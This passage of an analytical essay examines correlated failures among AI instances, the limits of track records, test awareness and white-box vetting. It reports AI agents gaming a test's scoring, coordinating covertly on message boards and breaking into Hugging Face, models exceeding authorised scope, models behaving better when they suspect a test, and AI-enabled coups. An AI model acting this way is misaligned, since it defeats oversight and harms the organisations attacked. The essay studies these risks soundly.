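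Adding more instances doesn't even out this variation. Insurers can cover many houses against fire because the standard deviation of total losses shrinks relative to the average as the number of independent risks grows. With a correlation of 0.01 between instances, the standard deviation stays at about ten times the average however many instances there are.

Correlation also weakens backups. Suppose a bank has two AI checkers look at every large payment, and each misses a fraud once in 10,000 times. If they fail independently, both miss the same fraud once in 100 million times. Engineers who doubt this often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share β of each component's failures has a cause that disables both. The probability that both checkers fail is then

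βp + [(1 − β)p]².

If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, this comes to about 1 in 100,000, a thousand times the independent figure. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, so a third checker with the same weakness would hardly help. To put the first term at 1 in 100 million, the bank would have to know that only one failure in 10,000 had a shared cause. The 1% rule for pilots depends on a similar assumption.

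The bank could not easily test for this. If the checkers were independent, the bank would need several hundred million trial frauds to see even a few that both missed. In their NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. They also think the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

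### Twenty-seven students and forty-eight AI programs

Software engineers had hoped that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. In N-version programming, the versions run side by side and the majority answer wins. Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures are independent in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote an anti-missile program that had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases, after which the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference program.

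Six of the students' programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on two tests. About half the faults occurred in more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer works to limited precision. Attending the same lectures cannot fully explain the shared faults, because those that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved students from both universities.

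Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused some of these critics of describing it inaccurately.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models from several developers and had each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 trial cases and went on to a million tests.

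| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Average failures per program, per million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | about 37 | 131 |

The students' average and voting figures follow from Knight and Leveson's published failure counts, assuming that a group of three loses the vote whenever two members fail the same test.

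Voting reduced the failures of the students' programs about 19-fold, but those of the AI programs only threefold. If the AI programs had failed independently, a group of three would have lost the vote about once in three million tests. They evidently tended to fail in large groups, so two faulty programs could often outvote a sound one. The number of joint failures doesn't reflect this, because it counts a test once whether two programs fail on it or twenty. By that measure, the AI programs look more independent than the students' programs, with about four times the expected number of joint failures compared with ten times for the students.

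This is the closest thing to a direct comparison between people and AI, and it suggests that the AI programs had more in common, but it covers only one task. The 48 programs also include several by the same model in different languages, and choosing three unrelated models might have worked better. Ron and colleagues recommend the method despite the shared failures because about two-thirds of the possible groups of three did not fail at all in a million tests.

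They trace many of those failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguity had caused any of the students' shared faults. If the newer explanation is right, clearer instructions would remove some of the correlation without changing the models.

### Different companies, the same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

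Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A bank that buys its two checkers from different suppliers may therefore be getting less variety than it thinks.

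These percentages need some caution. Some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are more tempting than others, so human students would probably also agree more than 33 per cent of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes. Two accurate models could then both give the correct answer and be marked wrong, which would make their errors look more alike than they are. The 60 per cent figure applies only when both models have failed, so it can't replace β in the calculation about the checkers. It still matters to the bank, because two checkers that are both wrong will disagree and alert somebody only if they make different mistakes.

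*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) addresses another difficulty, that two good models often agree simply because both are usually right. If two independent models are each right on 90 per cent of questions, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results will match on 82 per cent by chance. A standard measure of similarity divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two models this accurate actually match on 91 per cent of questions, they exceed chance by 9 points out of a possible 18, which gives 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They too found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

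The researchers then tested how AI models mark each other's work, a method developers increasingly rely on because people cannot read everything the models produce. All nine judge models gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, passed 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from a model by Meta, even though the small model had scored 41 per cent and Meta's 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the test. This is a problem for the hope that other AI systems could serve as independent reviewers, like the outside surgeons who advise a hospital board, because a judge tends to approve the mistakes it would have made itself.

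Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers ranked the same applicants and each interviewed its top quarter. If the employers ranked people at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used an AI model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that agreement is legitimate, because employers ought to agree about someone who plainly can't do the job. But an applicant whom the models underrate for a bad reason can't escape that judgement by applying elsewhere, as she might if the employers had different prejudices.

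Both studies used models that are now at least a year and a half old. If models' mistakes have kept converging as the models improve, today's leading systems are more alike than those were. The programs Ron and colleagues collected from 2026 models are better evidence on this question than the older trend is.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were trying to cheat by finding out how the test's automatic scoring worked. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 took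 part in the break-in. METR traced about 95 per cent of the agents involved to a single internal research model.

METR reports that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. These agents were reading one another's messages, sharing discoveries and giving one another tasks, so this was coordination, in which one agent's action leads another to act. A crowd of quite different people might also have joined in if each saw the others doing so. A million-instance failure involves correlation, which can occur with no contact at all, as it did among Knight and Leveson's students.

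There is some evidence that the copies had similar tendencies before they were in contact. METR found that many agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, independently started looking for ways to cheat. The agent that set up the main message board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had also found ways to exchange messages during training in May and June.

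But the agents' circumstances were also similar. OpenAI says that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These tasks may have affected the agents as a confusing specification affected the programs that Ron and colleagues tested. Only a small minority of the agents launched found the board, so the 90 per cent figure applies to a group that had already gone astray.

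Researchers couldn't measure the correlation ρ from one incident. If every agent independently had a 90 per cent chance of joining such an attack, about 480 of the 533 would have joined even with no correlation. To measure ρ, researchers would have to put isolated copies in the same tempting situation on many occasions and see whether their misconduct clustered on certain occasions.

The incident suggests that shared weights make coordination easier. METR noticed that agents often understood one another's very terse messages immediately, and suggested that this might be because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. But the group was far from fully coordinated. Agents got in one another's way, and OpenAI quotes some that refused to take part because they thought the attack was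 unethical. METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records and expects it missed some of their errors, so the details may change.

### Why coups need many people

Some agents refused to join the attack, but it went ahead without them. Refusals matter more when a plan needs nearly everyone. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to occupy the capital and technicians to keep the power stations running. Afterwards he needs officials to collect taxes. Any of them can refuse, warn the government or stay at home.

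Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without persuading many people to help, because AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or a developer might secretly train them to serve somebody else. A group could also gain a decisive advantage if it alone had access to the most capable systems.

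Suppose a coup needs 20 unit commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of going along with it. All 20 would do so only about 1 per cent of the time. If one AI model ran all 20 units and also had an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the plotters would get their forces 80 per cent of the time. This is alarming even if the model is no less trustworthy than an officer.

Real officers don't decide independently, which weakens the argument somewhat. Many wait to see who is winning and then join that side, so a coup that starts well can gather support quickly. About half of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset succeeded despite the number of people they required. But the dataset covers only open attempts, and nobody knows how many generals never tried because they expected their colonels to refuse.

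Correlation could also help the government. A model with a 1 per cent chance of obeying an illegal order would stop the imaginary coup as reliably as the 20 officers, and nobody could bribe it one unit at a time. The outcome therefore depends largely on what developers train such a model to do and on who can check that they have done it.

The kind of assurance matters too. A guarantee that a military AI system will always follow its commander's orders would satisfy many buyers, but it would also make a coup easier. The guarantee would need to cover refusing unlawful orders, including those from the system's owners. This is a good answer to the control version of the double-standard objection. States trust soldiers whose values they have not verified, but they rarely depend on any one soldier. They depend on a large number of people not all agreeing to do the same terrible thing, and they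 lose that protection if the soldiers are copies of one model.

### Do people fail together too?

People are not independent either. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without speaking to one another. Doctors who follow the same guideline will all give the wrong treatment if the guideline is wrong, and an army can commit an atrocity because its soldiers obey the same order or believe the same ideology. By the same variance formula, a correlation of only 0.0001 in a workforce of a million is enough to raise the standard deviation from 10 to about 100.

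This reply is right that the difference is one of degree, because human errors are correlated too. But the degree matters a great deal, because raising the correlation from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times larger again. People who share a guideline still differ in where they trained, what they have seen and how tired they are, and some will ignore the guideline. Instances of one model can also receive different information and answer the same question differently, but they all share any fault in the weights.

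Researchers have little direct evidence on how large the gap is. The programming experiments suggest that AI systems share more failures than students do. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different AI models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. No one seems to have measured how correlated errors are both among doctors and among diagnostic systems that do the same job, for example. Regulators should want that kind of measurement if they plan to base a stricter standard on correlation.

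### Mixing models and repairing them

An objector can accept that copies of one model are dangerous and suggest using several models. The evidence supports this up to a point, since voting among three programs removed about two-thirds of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues. Adding suppliers helps less than their number would suggest, particularly if buyers all want the most accurate models, which make the most similar errors. A buyer would do better to measure how often two candidates fail on the same cases and pick a pair that rarely do, even if one is slightly less accurate. To guard against a coup, a state could divide its forces between models from developers who answer to different people, though it would also have to stop one developer from taking over the others.

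The other practical reply is that one repair can fix every copy. If a hospital discovers that its surgeons have all learned a bad technique, it has to retrain each of them, and some will go back to their old habits. A developer can correct a model once and replace every instance it runs within days. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. It also reports that models' tendency to break into computer infrastructure in the same kind of test can drop more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software ChatGPT's customers get. OpenAI designed that test after the incident and measured the result itself, but even a much smaller improvement would be hard to achieve so quickly in a human workforce.

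A repair to an AI system can quickly reach every instance. This is a real advantage, and for frequent small mistakes it may outweigh the instances' tendency to make the same errors. But a bad repair spreads just as quickly, and any repair depends on someone noticing the fault. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, but the company's security staff did not discover the wider activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. A repair also comes too late for a failure that nobody survives, and a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies.

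Developers can limit that last danger by giving a new version to 1 per cent of users first. If the fault appears at once, the other 99 per cent avoid it. The precaution fails if the fault stays hidden until a rare event, such as a financial panic, triggers it, because by then everyone may be using the new version.

### Too alike or too varied?

The argument from correlation seems to contradict Hill's reply to the objection, which relied on the claim that AI systems vary too much to be predictable in the way people are. Critics can't simply call AI too varied when discussing transparency and too uniform when discussing scale.

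The two arguments are partly compatible because they compare different things. Hill is concerned with how AI systems differ from people and how fast they change. The correlation argument concerns instances running at the same time. All the instances a bank uses this month may be identical, very unlike a human clerk, and quite different from the ones it will use next year. In that case the bank has both problems, because it knows little about how the new model fails, and each failure will occur everywhere the bank uses the model at once.

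The evidence about models from different companies is harder to reconcile with Hill's view. If those models make the same mistakes, they are less varied than he suggests, and experience with one is better evidence about the others than he allows. Likewise, an objector who proposes mixing models as a safeguard is relying on them to be different, and so can't also assume that one model's good record carries over to the next.

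## What can a track record prove?

One model's good record can support trust in the next model only if it is evidence that the first was safe. People who trust a pilot or a surgeon often point to years of work without a disaster, and an AI developer can point to the millions of people who already use its model without harm. Simple statistics limit how much such a record can prove about rare disasters.

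### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on each of n independent trials. The chance that it gets through all of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a statistician can ask how large p would have to be for a clean record to have only a 5 per cent chance. That means solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

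p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. "Confidence" here means that if the true rate were any higher, a record with no failures would occur less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 3/n may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand.

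A new airline pilot in the United States usually needs at least 1,500 hours of flying experience. If a pilot has flown that long without an accident, and each hour counts as a trial, her record shows with 95% confidence only that her accident rate is below 3/1,500, or one accident per 500 hours. At that rate, she would have nearly two accidents in a working year of 900 hours, and no airline would employ her.

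| Hours without a failure | Highest hourly failure rate the record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1,500 (a new US airline pilot) | 1 in 500 |
| 6,763 (the Germanwings captain, if all were free of accidents) | about 1 in 2,250 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The aviation doctors who devised the 1% rule started from a limit of one fatal accident in ten million hours. To prove from her record alone that she met this limit, a pilot would have to fly 30 million hours without a fatal accident, which would take more than 33,000 years.

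Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by another route. They imagined an observer with no prior opinion about a system, who watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half, and the observer can be 95 per cent sure of no more than the next 53. To expect a billion failure-free hours with even odds, an observer must either have seen a billion already or have had good reasons for confidence before starting to watch. In one example, a tester needs a system that will probably run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only 1,000. The tester must in effect believe before the test that the system will probably last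 that long, because the test adds almost no evidence.

### The pilots who flew before

Nearly all the evidence that an airline pilot will land safely comes from other pilots' flights. According to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. A pilot's own logbook mainly helps to confirm that she belongs in the same group as the pilots who flew them.

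She very probably does, because she learned from much the same syllabus as other pilots, passed the same kind of checks and flies the same types of aircraft, and her brain works much as theirs do. Their record also includes flights by pilots who were ill, careless or, in a few cases, suicidal, so a passenger can rely on the average without knowing which kind of pilot is in the cockpit.

Littlewood and Strigini discuss when engineers may reason this way about a new product. They identify two possible errors. The sample of old products may be too small to show how often such products fail, or the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. They thought the second error was especially hard to rule out for software, since nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

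Even without that problem, a small sample gives little comfort. If an observer starts with no opinion and sees a method succeed n times out of n, the probability that it will succeed the next time is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If a developer has released ten models and all of them turned out to be safe, the probability that the eleventh is unsafe is one in 12. An airline that had seen 10,000 graduates of one flying course turn out well could put the risk for the next graduate at about one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this way of estimating risk optimistic for software, because it assumes that each new product resembles the last.

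An objector can reply that people have held billions of conversations with AI models without a catastrophe. This large sample is good evidence about conversations, but it provides little evidence about a successor that could cause a catastrophe, because most of those models could not have caused one even if they had tried.

The objection is stronger for heads of government than for airline pilots, because AI's lack of a track record separates it much less clearly from heads of government. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If each of the 81 years since then counts as an independent trial, the rule of three shows only that the yearly chance is below 3/81, or about one in 27. Fewer than 20 people have held the American presidency in that time, and each faced different crises. People can trust a new airline captain because of a huge and relevant record, but they have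 nothing like it for a new president.

### Three billion hours in 125 days

Aircraft designers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. A million instances of an AI model running day and night with the same failure rate would have about nine failures a year.

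By the rule of three, proving such a rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of a system. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), worked through a stricter case, a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies, and concluded that testing could not establish reliability at this level.

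They did not allow for a system that a company can copy almost at will. A million copies running continuously would accumulate three billion hours of experience in 125 days. This scale makes a faulty model very dangerous, but it also seems to give AI developers a way to prove safety that no airline has had for a pilot.

It would work if the model stayed the same for the whole period, if its work during those days were typical of its later work, and if the instances failed independently. These assumptions may be close enough to true for common, unrelated mistakes. For the disasters that worry people most, independence is the hardest of the three to defend.

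Suppose a trading model has a fault that appears only in a financial panic, and that panics come on average once in ten years. A given 125-day period has about a 97 per cent chance of containing no panic, so the model would very probably complete its three billion hours without a failure, and its developer would announce a failure rate below one per billion hours. In the next panic, all million instances would fail together. Averaged over the decade, each instance fails about once in 88,000 hours, more than 10,000 times as often as the developer claimed. Because all the instances ran through the same 125 days without a panic, their three billion hours included no test of this fault.

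Littlewood and Strigini mention, for example, that the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a target of at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. A fault in a recent software update made switches across AT&T's long-distance network knock one another out of service for about nine hours, as much downtime as the target allowed in 180 years.

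Longer testing may not reveal a shared fault either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two versions of a program fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as if their failures were independent. Testers could still run them for 100 years without seeing a joint failure.

Attackers also limit what a track record can prove. A bank can learn from ordinary use how often customers run into a fault by accident, but a thief searches for the fault on purpose and uses it again once he has found it. Even if a million customers have never run into the fault, the first thief who knows how to exploit it may succeed.

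A track record also includes only the failures that someone notices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after about 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid. Computers had become so fast and cheap that engineers could simulate far more testing than before, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the procedure for marking each result right or wrong could be trusted. The second doubt is serious for AI because a subtly wrong legal opinion, unlike a crashed aircraft, is easy to overlook and may count as a success for years.

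### What engineers accept instead

These limits also support the objection, because they apply to the machines that advocates of guarantees admire. The one-in-a-billion limit for airliners explicitly excluded software faults. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini summarised the official approach to aircraft software roughly as follows: regulators demand a very low probability of failure, nobody can prove it, and so regulators certify the software by some other, insufficient method. They admitted that some people called this a caricature. The other method is mainly to check that developers followed good procedures, and they found little hard evidence of how well these work.

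So passengers already trust software that nobody has shown to meet its numerical target. Someone who demands that an AI developer demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion is asking for more than aircraft makers have supplied. This is a double standard if the two systems are otherwise alike. But an aircraft's control software has a narrow job that engineers can write down, and each new design can borrow from trusted old ones. Littlewood and Strigini recommend such simple designs and small steps as ways of earning confidence that testing cannot give, and developers of large AI models have so far done nearly the opposite.

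Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with some of their supporters, who concluded that no software can ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. They suggested that if a society wants to use a system whose safety it cannot demonstrate, it could openly accept a less demanding requirement at first, as a political decision about risk. That would be more honest than overstating the evidence to meet the original requirement.

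### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars have come closest to earning a record in the way a profession does, but in 2016 the prospect looked poor. Kalra and Paddock noted in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that American drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles.

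That project became Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, and that they add about 50 million every quarter. Waymo collected most of those miles by selling rides to the public, which Kalra and Paddock had warned companies could not wait to do until test driving had proven their cars safe.

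| Who analysed it | Miles | What they counted | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Crashes with an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | Crashes a person would probably report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Waymo produced the first comparison itself. It counts every injury crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with police records of human drivers in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74 per cent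 lower. Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed journals.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made the second comparison. It found that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than human drivers', according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is very close to Waymo's own figure, but Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* rightly warns that the study covers older and fewer miles, so it supports Waymo's latest percentages without verifying them. The study also found that the cars' overall crash rate in Austin was 4 per cent higher than human drivers', according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

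The comparison leaves out motorways, and it almost never snows in the five areas it covers. Waymo also cannot yet adjust for the time of day. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports another criticism, that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the difference may come from automatic emergency braking. That would be a good reason to put better brakes in ordinary cars, but it would not make a Waymo any more dangerous to pedestrians.

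A lower death rate is harder to prove. The 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes that nobody dies along the way and uses a death rate for all American roads. Clubic notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo can only combine them with serious-injury crashes, and it reports 55 fewer crashes in this combined group than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 95 per cent. This implies that its cars were involved in about three.

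The totals also run from 2019 and cover several versions of the cars and their software. This isn't a big problem for ordinary injuries, because new data accumulate quickly. At the current rate, the cars have about 33 injury crashes in a quarter's 50 million miles. If a bad update doubled that rate, the company would see about 67 in the next quarter and would almost certainly notice. Serious crashes happen only about once in 90 million miles, so the company sees one in about half of all quarters, and a doubling of that rate could go unnoticed for years.

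Even so, this is strong evidence, and it answers the reliability version of the double-standard objection. A city that licenses Waymo has better data on how often Waymo's cars hurt people than on how often any individual taxi driver does. The lack of a track record justifies treating a new system differently only until it has one. But David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that the present system of collecting crash data was not good enough to monitor a large expansion, a problem regulators could fix.

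### New versions and new jobs

Waymo's cars do one job in a few cities, and everyone agrees on what counts as a crash. Barak says general-purpose AI is harder to make safe than aviation partly because it has no single outcome to track, such as whether the plane landed. A general model can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can. His other reason is time, since aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre about a hundredfold, while AI, in his comparison, might go from bicycles to spaceships in ten.

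Fast progress keeps resetting the track record. If a developer replaces its main model every four months, the 125 days of failure-free work will be complete at about the time the model is replaced. That record applies to the next model only to the extent that the two are similar, and developers release new models because they differ from the old ones.

Small repairs raise the same question. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix a fault can introduce a new one, and that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad fix could do. The only way they saw to be confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. Finding faults also gets steadily harder. In one military control system they examined, the testers had run the program for 22 times the average time between failures they could claim for it. After 90 more failures and repairs, the ratio was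 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running, so testers who remove every fault they find will still miss most of these.

A track record is also specific to a particular use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that the same program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and in 1993 nobody knew how to predict its reliability in one setting from tests in another. A hospital that has used a model for a year to write appointment letters has learned very little about how well the model would calculate drug doses. Good results on one task, like good exam results, are weaker evidence of other abilities in a machine than in a person.

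A developer could maintain a model's track record by freezing the model, giving it one job and counting its failures, much as Waymo counts crashes. A bank may want such a model to read cheques. But the developer would give up most of what makes a general model valuable, so commercial pressure discourages the kind of system that could most easily earn trust.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Unlike a bridge, which responds to an inspector's lorry as it would to any other, an AI model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, because artificial tests tend to be recognisable.

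Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. The score is the chance that a model rates a test record as more test-like than a record of real use, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 83 per cent, and human participants scored 92. That model is now old, and its successors are probably better at telling the two apart.

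Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and Anthropic found some evidence that it can. In the company's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's output expressed suspicion of a test in about 13 per cent of the transcripts. Researchers then weakened the activity inside the network that seemed to represent this suspicion, and in some cases the model behaved worse. The intervention may also have disturbed other things in the network, so the experiment does not show how much of the good behaviour depended on the suspicion.

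Even a modest effect of this kind can ruin a statistical argument. A model might misuse its access in one real job out of 100 but never when it suspects a test. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model recognises all of them, the developer will see no misuse. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the rate of misuse, but the true rate in use is more than 30 times higher. Running more tests that the model recognises would only lower the limit, moving it further from the true rate.

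People can deceive their examiners in the same way. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and sold secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed two lie-detector tests while spying for Moscow. Colleagues watched both men for years and saw mostly ordinary office work. Their good records were genuine, but they came from situations in which a spy and a loyal officer behave alike.

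Intelligence agencies keep hiring people anyway, again because of the reference class. They know from a century of experience that few officers have spied for another country, and they limit how much any one officer can see. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many AI models would behave well only until they had a real opportunity to do harm. The number might be zero. But if a model did have this disposition, all of its instances probably would, whereas most of Hanssen's colleagues at the FBI were loyal.

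The best remedy is to monitor the model's real work, where there are no signs of a test. Waymo built its track record this way too, but the method works only where society can survive the failures it reveals.

### The incidents of 2026

AI systems did fail during tests in 2026, sometimes with effects outside the tests. The attack on Hugging Face was the largest case. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, and Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In September, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

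Ten failures in 122 runs is a rate of about 8 per cent, but this doesn't measure how often AI agents misbehave in general. Security testers choose tasks that are likely to lead a model to break rules, and they sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what it can do without them. A customer's request for help with a spreadsheet is much less likely to lead a model to break rules, and more of the safeguards are on. The figure is rough even for the test conditions, because ten failures in 122 independent runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 15 per cent.

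The company disclosures cannot give a rate either, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The number of incidents a company finds also depends on how carefully it searches its records, so a simple count would make a more careful company look worse.

Failures can still disprove a claim much faster than successes can prove one. A developer might have claimed that its model would take such actions in fewer than one run in 100 under the institute's conditions. If that were true, the chance of ten or more cases in 122 independent runs would have been less than one in a million. To support the same claim by testing, the developer would have needed about 300 runs with no failures. Similarly, OpenAI did not have to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority in customers' hands before deciding not to release it.

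## Is AI easier to vet than a person?

Before any customer had used GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI learned that it might exceed its authority. An employer can rarely learn as much about a job applicant, who will take only so many tests, remembers each one and keeps her thoughts to herself. Some AI researchers therefore argue that the differences between AI and people, which others cite in reply to the double-standard objection, make AI easier to vet.

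The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, called this the white box argument. Quintin Pope made a similar case in the same online debate. Their joint essay later that year, "AI is easy to control", put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

### Read and write access

Belrose calls human brains black boxes because researchers can't observe most of what happens in them. A brain has 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion connections. Electrodes reach a tiny fraction of these, and scanners pick up only coarse signals such as blood flow. Parents and schools have to shape children from the outside, by example, reward and punishment, and sometimes get the opposite of what they wanted. A neural network is a white box in Belrose's sense because its developers can read and change every value in it with almost no effort.

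By this definition, a network can be a white box even if nobody understands it. Developers can improve it anyway, because a standard calculation tells them which way to adjust each weight. Let w stand for all the weights, and L(w) for how badly the model does on its training examples. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient ∇L(w), which gives the effect on L of a slight change in each weight. The developers then replace w with

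w − η∇L(w),

where η is a small step size, and repeat this many times. A school with the same power could work out which of a pupil's synapses to strengthen to make him slightly more honest. Belrose thinks a model could hardly hide a murderous plan from this procedure, known as gradient descent. The calculation takes in everything the network does, and a secret plan doesn't help a model to win human approval, so training would tend to remove it.

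Pope adds that AI models are much better research subjects than people. After each experiment, a researcher can restore the model to its exact earlier state, so one test can't affect the next. The model has no legal right to refuse. A successful method also works on every copy, so a developer could sensibly spend 50 million dollars making one model perfectly controllable, which would be a poor investment in a single employee.

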